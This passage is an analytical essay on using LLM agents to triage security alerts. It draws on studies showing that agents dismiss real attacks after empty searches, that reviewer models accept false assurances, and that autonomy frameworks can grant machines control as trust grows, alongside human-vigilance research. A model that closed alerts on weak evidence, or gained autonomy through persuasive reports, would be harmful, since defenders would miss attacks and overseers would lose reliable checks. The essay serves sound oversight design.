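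The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks, but still missed 40% of them. Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine are calculated from the totals and scores that Tsegai and colleagues report.

All five approaches missed the same 26 attacks. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five flagged it would still have caught 199 attacks, far more than any one approach caught. But the shared errors limit the gain from adding more agents of the same kind.

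Many of the misses followed searches that returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can be evidence of safety, but its strength depends on the search:

odds of safety after an empty search = odds before × (chance of an empty result if harmless ÷ chance of an empty result if an attack)

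Suppose an agent searches for file downloads after the Moscow login. If the search would come back empty for 96% of harmless logins but only 20% of attacks, an empty result multiplies the odds that the login was harmless by 4.8. But if the agent misspells the account name, searches the wrong hour, or needs a log that nobody collects, the search comes back empty whether or not the login was an attack, so the result doesn't change the odds.

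In the test, an empty search gave the agents almost no evidence about whether an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, agents dismissed the alert in 1,148 investigations without finding a single record. About 82% of those investigations concerned harmless alerts, the same proportion as in the whole sample. Dismissing alerts after an empty search seemed sound because most alerts were harmless.

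### How AIDA reduced the misses to seven

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which sets a stricter standard for dismissing alerts. A Strategist agent chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. Ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. An Adversary agent receives the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A Judge agent then decides or requests another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

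On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks and escalated about 12 harmless alerts. It averaged 4.8 tool calls before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The original five approaches made about as many calls before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

The reduction in missed attacks seems to come mostly from how the Strategist gathers and interprets evidence, rather than from the debate between agents. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, always to dismiss a false alarm, so it reduced false alarms but never caught an attack that the Strategist had dismissed. In a smaller test with 54 attacks, the Strategist alone caught 50, the same number as the full system, and processed less than a fifth as much text.

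The test is also easier than its size suggests. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no false alarms. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, so it would have produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than AIDA did. A SOC could not have known this in advance but would soon have learned it from reviewing the alerts. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning, including one for an attacker gaining higher privileges, which is more serious than a scan. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, and in a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA missed one of 20.

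### Results with newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these miss rates may not apply to current models, but newer models also dismiss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google models, including Gemini 4, on logs from a simulated large technology company. Triage by a language model removed 90% of the false alarms but also closed 31–44% of the attacks it received. When a fixed policy limited which alerts the model could close, Gemini 4 closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulations, but it closed four attacks in three new simulations. Canale designed the simulations alone, and real logs may be harder because the simulated company recorded every layer of its systems.

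A newer model isn't always better at analysing alerts. In Elastic's scores from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon got 9 out of 10, the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-6 Astra got 4, and Elastic advises against using any model that scores 5 or less. Elastic tested each model with only three prompts, all about a single real intrusion, so the scores don't show how well a model recognises false alarms.

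Agents also depend on the alert for a starting point. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models raw Windows logs with no alert and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. Those models are now several versions old, but the result suggests that a good triage agent may not find attacks that the detectors missed.

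### When one model relies on another tool's verdict

A SOC might have a second model check the first one's verdicts. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, offer evidence from a related task, auditing code for security flaws. They gave language models flawed functions and their repaired versions, along with notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes contained false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others contained false alarms that an existing check was missing.

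False assurances reduced accuracy more than false alarms did. With accurate notes, the model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions, but with false assurances about the same operations it found 64%. Two other models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. With deepseek-chat, they raised accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

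The model could often recognise a false assurance when it checked the claim, but it didn't always check during an audit. It disputed 80% of the false alarms in its audits and only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Adding that separate check to the audit raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new code. A second model gained only six points, which could be chance. Telling the models during the audit to treat the notes as unverified did not reliably help.

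A triage agent's report of "no suspicious activity found" is also an assurance, so a second model may accept it without repeating the search. Liu and Gao didn't test alerts, but AIDA's one miss in the second scenario fits this concern. The Strategist searched for a web address that appeared just once in the attack, and the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence. Agreement between agents is therefore weaker evidence than it appears if they all rely on the same search.

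### What each error means for the reviewer

If an agent wrongly dismisses an attack and closes the alert, no reviewer receives a report. If a reviewer does receive one, it contains an argument for the wrong verdict, and the list of searches may be more useful than the conclusion. The reviewer can check whether a search that found nothing would have found an attack, for example by running it on an event known to be in the logs. If the search misses the Moscow login that triggered the alert, its empty result is weak evidence that there was no attack.

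A false alarm takes up the reviewer's time, but the report at least lists specific evidence to check. Even a correct "malicious" verdict can include wrong details. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the security company Legion Security, tested five agent designs on 74 simulated attack scenarios. The agents found 82–88% of the addresses, domains and other indicators linked to the attacks, but only 61–72% of the indicators they reported were correct. A reviewer who blocked everything on the list could cut off harmless services and still leave some of the attacker's addresses unblocked.

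An "uncertain" verdict may mean the agent lacks local knowledge. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that the agent called 40 of 108 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set these up, but the agent's tools didn't contain that information. This gave the analysts good reason to expect a harmless explanation, though an attacker using the same kind of tunnel on campus would also benefit from that expectation.

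## Rules for dividing decisions between machine and person

An organisation that uses a scoring model or a triage agent has to decide which verdicts take effect without human review. A common rule sets two thresholds on the machine's estimate of how likely it is that an alert points to real harm. The machine dismisses alerts below the closing threshold, and locks the account or removes the post when an alert is above the action threshold. A person decides what to do with the alerts in between.

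### When closing an alert costs less than reviewing it

The closing threshold comes from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, M the cost of missing an attack, r the cost of a review, and h the share of attacks that reviewers miss even though they open the alert. Closing the alert costs pM on average. Reviewing it costs r, plus phM for the attacks the reviewer misses. If reviewers never raise false alarms, closing is cheaper when

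pM < r + phM, or p < r ÷ (M(1 − h))

Suppose a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $50,000. If reviewers miss 20% of the attacks they open, a review is worth its cost when the probability of an attack is at least 0.0005, or one attack in 2,000 alerts. If they miss 46%, that threshold rises to about 0.00074, or one in 1,350.

The threshold for review rises when reviewers miss more attacks, because each review prevents less harm. An alert with a one in 1,000 chance of being an attack carries an expected loss of $50. A $20 review prevents $40 of that loss if the reviewer misses 20% of attacks, but only $27 if the reviewer misses 46%. At a miss rate of 60%, the review prevents $20 of loss, which equals its cost. A reviewer who accepts every "benign" verdict misses every attack the machine labeled benign, so reviewing those alerts prevents no loss.

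The more reviewers defer to the machine, the stronger the financial case for leaving them out. A manager could cite a measured miss rate of 46% as a reason to auto-close more alerts, although getting reviewers to look more carefully might save more money. The miss rate in the formula has to come from alerts the machine scored low, which reviewers may check less carefully.

Reviewers sometimes raise false alarms, which can cost more than the review itself. If analysts wrongly lock 5% of the harmless accounts they examine, and each wrong lockout costs $2,000, reviewing a harmless alert costs $120 on average instead of $20. With a 20% miss rate, the closing threshold rises from 0.0005 to 0.003. If each false alarm instead costs only $100 of a senior colleague's time, the threshold rises to just 0.0006.

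Such small probabilities are hard to check. If the true rate of attacks is one in 2,000, a team would expect five in 10,000 alerts but could easily see anywhere from two to nine by chance. A team can therefore calculate the threshold precisely and still not know which alerts fall below it.

### When the machine should act alone

For the action threshold, let F be the cost of acting against a harmless account or post. If the action fully stops a real attack, acting costs (1 − p)F on average, and it is cheaper than review when

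p > (F − r) ÷ (F + hM)

If reviewers are perfect and a lockout costs $2,000, the machine should act alone only when the probability of an attack is above 0.99. If reviewers miss 20% of attacks, the threshold falls to 0.165, because a reviewer may miss the attack. If they miss 46%, it falls to 0.08. As reviewers miss more attacks, the range of probabilities at which alerts should go to them narrows at both the top and the bottom.

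At a threshold of 0.165, five out of six lockouts at the margin would hit innocent users. That is cheaper on these figures, but an organisation that counts only its own costs, and not the cost to those users, will set F too low. The formula also helps explain why organisations often automate mild actions first. If an unnecessary forced password change costs $100, the threshold at a 20% miss rate is below 0.01.

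### Limited capacity as a price

The formulas so far assume that a team can buy as many reviews as it wants at $20 each. The SOC with 3,000 daily alerts can review only 1,200. Its 1,800 unopened alerts contain three attacks, a rate of about 0.0017, which is well above the closing threshold of 0.0005. With a 20% miss rate, reviewing one of these alerts at random would cost $20 and prevent about $67 of expected loss, but the SOC has no analysts left to do it.

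An extra price on each review, written λ, brings capacity into the rule:

close when p < (r + λ) ÷ (M(1 − h))

The team raises λ until the alerts above the threshold fit into the available time. If that happens at a probability of 0.002, λ is $60, which is also the net gain the team would get from one more review. λ can be several times higher during a large phishing campaign and can fall to zero on a quiet night. If the threshold stays fixed despite these changes, analysts are idle at some hours and a backlog builds up at others.

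### Deferral when the queue is congested

Lykouris and Weng developed a mathematical model of content moderation in which sending a post to review has a greater downside when the queue is longer. Their software classifies each new post by provisionally leaving it up or taking it down, decides whether to admit it to the review queue, and chooses which waiting post to review next when a reviewer is free. These decisions affect one another, since admitting a post makes others wait, and a wrong classification does harm until a reviewer reverses it.

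According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms usually send borderline posts to human review, meaning those whose expected harm falls between two fixed thresholds. They object that a wrong decision about a borderline post may do little harm. Suppose each post has a net harm per day, which is negative if removing the post would be a loss. Half the posts of one type have a net harm of 0.1 and half have −0.1. The average is zero, which gives the software no basis for choosing, but leaving all of them up causes only 0.05 of avoidable harm per post per day. In another type, which uses ambiguous slang, 20% of posts have a net harm of 3 and 80% have −1. The average is −0.2, which favors leaving them up, but doing so causes 0.6 of avoidable harm per post per day. Reviewing a slang post therefore prevents twelve times as much harm on average as reviewing a post of the first type, although the first type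 is closer to the borderline.

Their algorithm, BACID, admits a post if

β × expected daily loss without review × days the post will be viewed ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

The constant β depends on the number of post types and the maximum post lifetime. With four types and a maximum of 100 days, β is 0.05. If posts of both types last 100 days, the left side is 3 for the slang post and 0.25 for the other. The software admits a slang post when no more than three are waiting, and admits the other type only when none are. To schedule reviews, it multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, picks the type with the highest result, and sends its oldest post to a reviewer.

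Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how far BACID can fall behind an idealised planner that has the same review capacity but gets each review without delay. For a fixed number of types, the average gap grows at most with the square root of the posts' maximum lifetime, so the limit doubles if posts stay in view four times as long. If software decides everything alone or sends everything to people, the gap can grow in direct proportion to the lifetime. In their example, one post arrives in each period and a single reviewer needs two periods on average to judge it. Without review, the software's errors are never corrected. If every post goes to the reviewer, the queue grows until most reviews come too late to matter. Lykouris and Weng also show that no fixed rule of this general kind can improve on square-root growth in every setting.

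The guarantee covers growth rates but not constant factors, so a platform can't use it to predict how many harmful posts it will miss. It also assumes that reviewers always see a post's true harm. If reviewers followed the machine's classification instead, adding a post to the review queue would take up a place and prevent little harm, much as in the threshold formula.

Admitting posts to review also helps software that is still learning how harmful each type of post is. Lykouris and Weng describe a platform where half the text posts are harmful and the queue of text posts awaiting review has always been longer than the queue of videos. Videos then start to arrive, and 95% are harmful. Software that schedules from the longest queue will almost certainly never send a video to a reviewer, so it never learns that most videos are harmful and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng's solution reserves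 one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the software has too little data on. This takes up little reviewer capacity and guarantees that people see some posts of every type whose classification could change as a result.

### Learning whom to ask

Researchers call the general problem of dividing decisions between machine and person "learning to defer". Lykouris and Weng trace one part of it to work from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that can decline to answer in exchange for a fixed penalty, as if an outside expert would then give the right answer. In related work on "selective sampling", the software always answers but can request the true answer afterwards, with a penalty for each request. Both lines of research treat the human answer as correct.

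More recent methods allow for human error. They train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which decides whether to pass the item to a person. Training counts the classifier's errors on the items it keeps, people's errors on the items passed to them, and a penalty for asking them. The system can therefore learn to pass on the items a person would judge better, which may not be those where the classifier's confidence is lowest.

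Neither a model nor an analyst can see inside encrypted traffic, so suppose the model gets 70% of those alerts right and analysts get 65%. On alerts about student-run servers, the model gets 90% right and analysts, who know the campus, get 99%. A team has 100 alerts of each kind and time to review only 100 of the 200.

| Rule | Traffic alerts right | Server alerts right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
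| Machine decides all | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Defer where the machine is least sure | 65 | 90 | 155 |
| Defer where people do better | 70 | 99 | 169 |

Deferring the uncertain alerts uses up all the analysts' time and gives a worse result than not asking them at all.

Some of the work that Lykouris and Weng cite extends deferral to several experts. The cost formula can include them if each reviewer has a separate miss rate for each kind of alert and a separate price for time. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being a cloud attack, and closing it without review would cost $500 on average. A cloud specialist misses 10% of such attacks, and a generalist misses 40%. If a review by either costs $20, the total expected cost is $70 with the specialist and $220 with the generalist. The alert should go to the specialist unless the specialist's time is worth over $150 more per review, for instance because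 harder cloud alerts are waiting, in which case it should go to the generalist.

Software can learn analysts' miss rates only from cases where someone later established the truth. The rates may also change with what analysts see. An analyst who misses 10% of cloud attacks when working unaided could miss far more after seeing that a machine labeled the alerts benign. A deferral rule trained on unaided decisions would then send that analyst too many alerts. A rule that sends every cloud alert to one specialist produces no new evidence about whether anyone else has learned to handle them. Few analysts judge enough real attacks of one kind for a precise estimate. Someone who misses two out of ten may have a true miss rate of 5% or 50%.

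### Choosing in advance where the machine may act

People can also decide in advance which cases to leave to the machine. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this with a model that detects toxic comments. A person searches for a keyword, looks at how the model handles the comments that contain it, and decides whether to trust the model on them. The system then reports a comment only if it contains one of the chosen keywords and the model predicts that it is toxic. A swear word that people often use in a friendly way would be a poor choice for a plain keyword filter, but it could be a good one here if the model can tell friendly uses from toxic ones.

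The experiment had 240 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some worked with a model trained on the same kind of comments it had to judge, and others with a model trained on different data. Lai and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the model's predictions, explanations of individual predictions, or an overview of the words the model relied on. They compared the resulting rules with the model alone and with keyword rules alone.

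Participants' rules raised the model's precision in both settings. When the model was trained on similar comments, combining it with the rules outperformed both the model alone and the keyword filter. When it was trained on different data, the rules helped, but the keyword filter still did better. Choosing where to trust a model couldn't make up for its poor fit to the task, and a team would need to compare the combination with its own simple filter to find this out. Explanations helped participants find good rules more efficiently.

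Lai and colleagues judged the rules by their precision and by how many toxic comments they covered, because they assumed that moderators would take no action on comments outside the rules. Many volunteer moderators work this way. A SOC can't ignore alerts outside the trusted regions, so it would need another plan for them, such as sending them all to analysts. The study's participants were crowdworkers with no community of their own to protect. Experienced moderators might choose better or more cautious rules.

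A SOC's rule might let an agent close impossible-travel alerts only when both addresses belong to the company's own VPN. Microsoft delegates a much broader set of decisions by closing reported emails that its agent has judged harmless. Setting rules in advance moves the risk of over-reliance from reviewing alerts to writing the rule. The person writing it can examine a hundred past cases without a queue waiting, and so should judge better than a reviewer with a few seconds per alert. But a mistake in the rule affects every alert it covers, and the rule may become wrong when attackers or the company's network change.

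### What analysts prefer and what frameworks propose

Analysts may not want to share individual decisions with a machine. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about who should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. They favoured fully human or fully automated handling and showed little interest in anything in between. Tilbury and Flowerday see this as an obstacle to introducing automation and recommend gradual change.

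The survey measured preferences, so it can't show which arrangement catches more attacks. Analysts might dislike mixed handling because it leaves them responsible for verdicts they had little time to check, or because they have used bad tools. The first reason would be a sensible objection, since a person who approves the machine's verdicts without investigating adds delay and very little protection.

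Proposals for graded autonomy use those intermediate arrangements. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Each level corresponds to a range of values for an autonomy score, A, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Level | A | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | Analysts do everything by hand |
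| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | AI ranks alerts and recommends steps; analysts decide |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | AI handles routine steps and waits for approval of critical ones |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | AI carries out defined tasks; analysts supervise and take the exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | AI runs most operations; analysts audit it and set policy |

They place blocking a known malicious address at 0.8 to 1.0, sorting phishing emails with human review at 0.4 to 0.7, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown flaw at 0.1 to 0.3. The score depends on a task's complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust in the system T, all between 0 and 1:

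A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, unrelated to the price of review above. With both weights at 0.5, a task with complexity 0.5 and risk 0.8 scores about 0.55 when trust is 0.3, which puts it at Level 2. When trust reaches 0.6, the score rises to 0.74 and the task moves to Level 3.

When trust is 1, the formula sets autonomy to 1 however risky the task, so a fully trusted system could shut down a hospital's network without human approval. In the threshold formula, by contrast, the harm from a mistake counts in full no matter how much people trust the machine. Mohsin and colleagues also define trust as a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. An agent that started writing clearer reports would therefore gain autonomy even if it became no more accurate. Since detailed reports can make wrong verdicts look well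 supported, the rule itself could encourage over-reliance.

The levels are still a useful description of who does what, and they conflict with the survey less than they seem to, because autonomy can differ from task to task. A SOC could fully automate the blocking of known malicious addresses and leave unfamiliar attacks entirely to people, which would make the SOC mixed overall without mixing the work within any single task. Two thresholds divide alerts in much the same way. The conflict is sharpest at Level 2, where an analyst approves actions that the machine has prepared, and the analysts' reluctance deserves attention there. The two papers agree on the pace of change. Mohsin and colleagues suggest that a new malware detector should only monitor at first and take action once the team has confirmed its accuracy.

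### Decisions reserved for people

Some actions do so much damage when wrong that an organisation never wants a machine to take them alone. In the formula, a very large F pushes the action threshold towards 1. No one can undo a police visit to an innocent person's home, whereas an administrator can unlock an account in minutes. Privacy and accountability are further reasons to involve a person in such actions, even if the machine is more accurate.

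A referral to the police needs its own threshold. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the good a referral does if it is, and F the harm a referral does if it isn't. Referral is better than doing nothing when p is above F ÷ (F + B). If B is four times F, the threshold is 20%. If B is a hundred times F, the threshold is about 1%, and about 99 of every 100 referrals just above it would concern people who were not going to hurt anyone. Reviewers can't settle that trade-off case by case, so the organisation has to decide it.

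In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities", and human reviewers then examined it. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but decided not to because its rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The police have confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

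O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The company had since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria.

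Accounts differ on whether the reviewers themselves wanted to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty complaints by people who were at the school. The complainants allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended alerting the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played a part and says the executive named in the complaints was not involved in the decision.

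In both versions of events, the software flagged the account, people opened it, and the company took the milder of two actions, so people were not trusting a machine's all-clear. A better ranking or more attentive reviewers would not have changed the outcome if the referral rule had stayed the same or if someone other than the reviewers had the final say. The effect of a referral is also uncertain, since Associated Press reports that the attacker already had a history of mental health contacts with the police.

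Reserving a decision for people helps only in cases that reach them. After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found the account only after the police had released the attacker's name.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process as of April 2026. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag conversations, and trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk.

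OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge the new rule, an outsider would need to know how many flagged accounts reviewers examined and how many of the referrals involved a real threat.

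## How false alarms and rare attacks affect reviewers

An analyst who has closed a hundred harmless alerts in a row expects the next one to be harmless too, even without a machine's verdict. False alarms and rare attacks can therefore change how carefully analysts examine alerts. Ranking the queue adds to this effect because it makes attacks much rarer in some parts of the queue than in others.

### Compliance and reliance

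People may trust an alarm when it sounds, when it stays silent, or both. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual task modelled on controlling a production process, with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how trustworthy the warnings were, but they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Meyer suggested that trust has two dimensions, compliance when the alarm sounds and reliance when it stays silent. Meyer's later *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* treats them as two forms of response.

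Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. Reliance in this sense is narrower than "over-reliance", which can involve too much of either. Too much compliance leads reviewers to act on false alarms (commission errors), and too much reliance leads them to miss attacks that set off no alarm (omission errors).

False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance. An analyst who has opened forty impossible-travel alerts caused by VPNs will be slow to act on the forty-first, but has no new reason to worry about accounts that raised no alert. If an intruder then gets in without triggering an alert, the analyst may start searching those accounts by hand. Analysts see false alarms every day and rarely learn of a miss, so ordinary SOC work reduces compliance and leaves reliance mostly intact.

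### Probability matching

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest responded to all the alarms or none.

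Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person responds to 25 at random. On average, about six of those will be true, and the person will ignore the other 19 true alarms. Ignoring every alarm would give more correct decisions (75 instead of about 62), and responding to every alarm would catch all 25 true ones. However serious it is to miss a true alarm or respond to a false one, one of these two strategies does at least as well as matching.

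Security analysts can usually check an alert before they decide. According to earlier research cited in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, people second-guess alarms more often when they know the system is unreliable, and move towards accepting or ignoring every alarm when they have no information to check. Matching is therefore a greater risk when analysts decide how closely to examine an alert than when they reach a final verdict. If 1% of alerts are real, an analyst who matched that rate would take about one alert in a hundred seriously.

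### The Wilmington experiment

The University of North Carolina Wilmington experiment, which used the Seattle and Moscow login, tested how false alarms affect people who can check the evidence. The participants came from mailing lists for computing students, two computer security courses and the university's IT security office, so most were probably not professional analysts. The experimenters excluded one person who failed an attention check and analyzed the results from the other 51.

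Each person judged 50 impossible-travel alerts using the playbook. Half the alerts were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other. The experimenters didn't tell participants the false-alarm rate or whether their decisions were right.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real attacks among the 50 alerts | 25 | 7 |
| Precision of escalations, median | 0.80 | 0.33 |
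| Minutes on the task, median | 13.4 | 18.8 |
| Share of attacks escalated, median | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of attacks escalated, mean | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Share of all alerts judged correctly, mean | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in attacks caught was not. The 47% fall in precision given in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. Relative to 0.80, precision fell by 59%.

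The base rate can explain nearly all of the drop in precision. The mean scores imply that people in the 50% group escalated about 7 of their 25 false alarms (28%), and people in the 86% group about 10 of their 43 (23%). At the 50% group's rates, someone judging the 86% group's alerts would have escalated five or six of the seven attacks and about twelve false alarms, for a precision of 31%, close to the 86% group's median of 33%. The result therefore doesn't show that seeing more false alarms made people worse at recognising them. It would still be a problem for a SOC, because two thirds of the alerts that reached senior analysts would be false.

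The extra time, about 40%, may also come partly from the mix of alerts. A false alarm could take longer to judge because the participant has to look up travel times or consider whether a VPN was used. If false alarms took about 24 seconds each and real attacks about 8, the mix alone would explain the gap between the groups' averages of 21.4 and 15.6 seconds per alert. The experimenters say comparing decision times for true and false alarms needs more analysis.

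The experiment found no significant difference in missed attacks, but it can't rule out a moderate loss of detection. The 86% group's mean detection rate was nine points lower, though its median was slightly higher, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if there were no real effect (p = 0.098). Everyone in that group saw the same seven attacks, so one or two unusually easy or hard ones could have hidden a real effect or created a false one.

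The two groups were equally confident in their decisions and reported similar workload and frustration. An hour in a computer lab may be too short for people to grow weary of false alarms. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", a habit that could fade after months of false alarms.

### When attacks become rarer still

Fourteen per cent of the alerts in the 86% group were real attacks, far more than in most SOCs. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested attack rates of 1%, 5% and 20% by having participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. On such a curve, accuracy falls by about as many points when the rate drops from 20% to 2% as when it drops from 2% to 0.2%.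 But each participant at the 1% rate saw only three attacks, so individual scores were very coarse.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as software removes more of them. The software can still be worth having. If a filter cuts 100 attacks to 10 and the share people catch falls from 80% to 60%, four attacks succeed instead of 20. Sawyer and Hancock also consider the possibility of one side deliberately making attacks rare to wear down the other side's human operators.

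A smaller experiment suggests that the harm from rare attacks depends on pace. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 volunteers watch a scrolling list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when an address and port number matched an earlier entry. At eight updates a minute, people detected 89% of matches whether matches appeared in 5% or 20% of updates. At sixteen updates a minute, they detected 56% at the 5% rate and 77% at the 20% rate. Each combination of pace and rarity had only six people, and the interaction between the two narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). If it is real, reviewers who rush through a queue with few attacks are especially likely to miss them. Detection also dropped in the last ten minutes, from about 80% to 69% across all groups.

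### Learning what an attack looks like

Rarity can also stop people from learning to detect threats. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012) trained 38 people on ten sequences of 25 network events. Threats made up 12% of the events for one group and 52% for the other. Both groups then judged a final sequence with 32% threats. The group trained on frequent threats caught 81% of the threats in that sequence, and the group trained on rare threats caught 37%. The groups' false-alarm rates did not differ significantly.

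Participants had to work out that a threat was an event started by an outside user and accompanied by an alert. After each sequence they learned how many they had got right and wrong, but not which ones. In their written explanations, people trained on frequent threats often mentioned both clues. Those trained on rare threats often mentioned the outside user but were more likely to look for the word "malicious", an unreliable sign. With three threats in each sequence instead of thirteen, they had few chances to test a theory.

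Dutt and colleagues recommend training analysts on scenarios with many threats. A new analyst who learns only from a live queue is closer to the 12% group, or worse off. The study doesn't show that experienced analysts forget what attacks look like, since all the participants were learning an artificial rule from scratch.

### Why the experiments disagree

Sawyer and Hancock found that people missed more email attacks as the attacks became rarer, but the Wilmington experiment found no significant loss. The Wilmington experimenters point out that the email effect appeared at a 1% attack rate, far below their own 14%. The Wilmington comparison also had little power to detect a moderate loss. The tasks differed too, because email participants had to notice attacks while doing other work, while Wilmington participants had to decide on every alert and could consult a playbook.

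Another likely reason is what participants knew about the base rate. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell attacks from harmless items, written d′, from their reluctance to call something an attack, written c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

H is the share of attacks a person flags, F is the share of harmless items they flag, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who flags 84% of attacks and 16% of harmless items has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If they start to require stronger evidence before flagging an item and c rises to 1, they flag only 50% of attacks and about 2% of harmless items. Their d′ is still 2 because they are just as able to recognise attacks.

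*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, but their ability to recognise them did not reliably change. Reluctance increased more when experimenters told participants after every item whether they had been right. Small studies tended to report the largest increases, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

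Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested the effect of feedback by showing blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical specialists. Partway through, they cut the share of cancerous cells from 50% to 20% without telling participants. With feedback on each cell, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous, though the specialists changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. Wilmington participants had no feedback and no stated base rate, so based on these results we would expect little change in their reluctance. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Sawyer and colleagues found that detection fell at low rates even though they gave feedback only during training.

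People who know that attacks are rare can become reluctant to report one, even without feedback. Lyu and colleagues cite several experiments in which this happened, and working analysts certainly know that attacks are rare. Analysts may also get more one-sided feedback than people in a laboratory do. A senior colleague will often send an escalated alert back as a false alarm, but an attack that an analyst dismissed may never be discovered. Most of the errors analysts hear about are therefore false alarms, which teaches them to escalate less.

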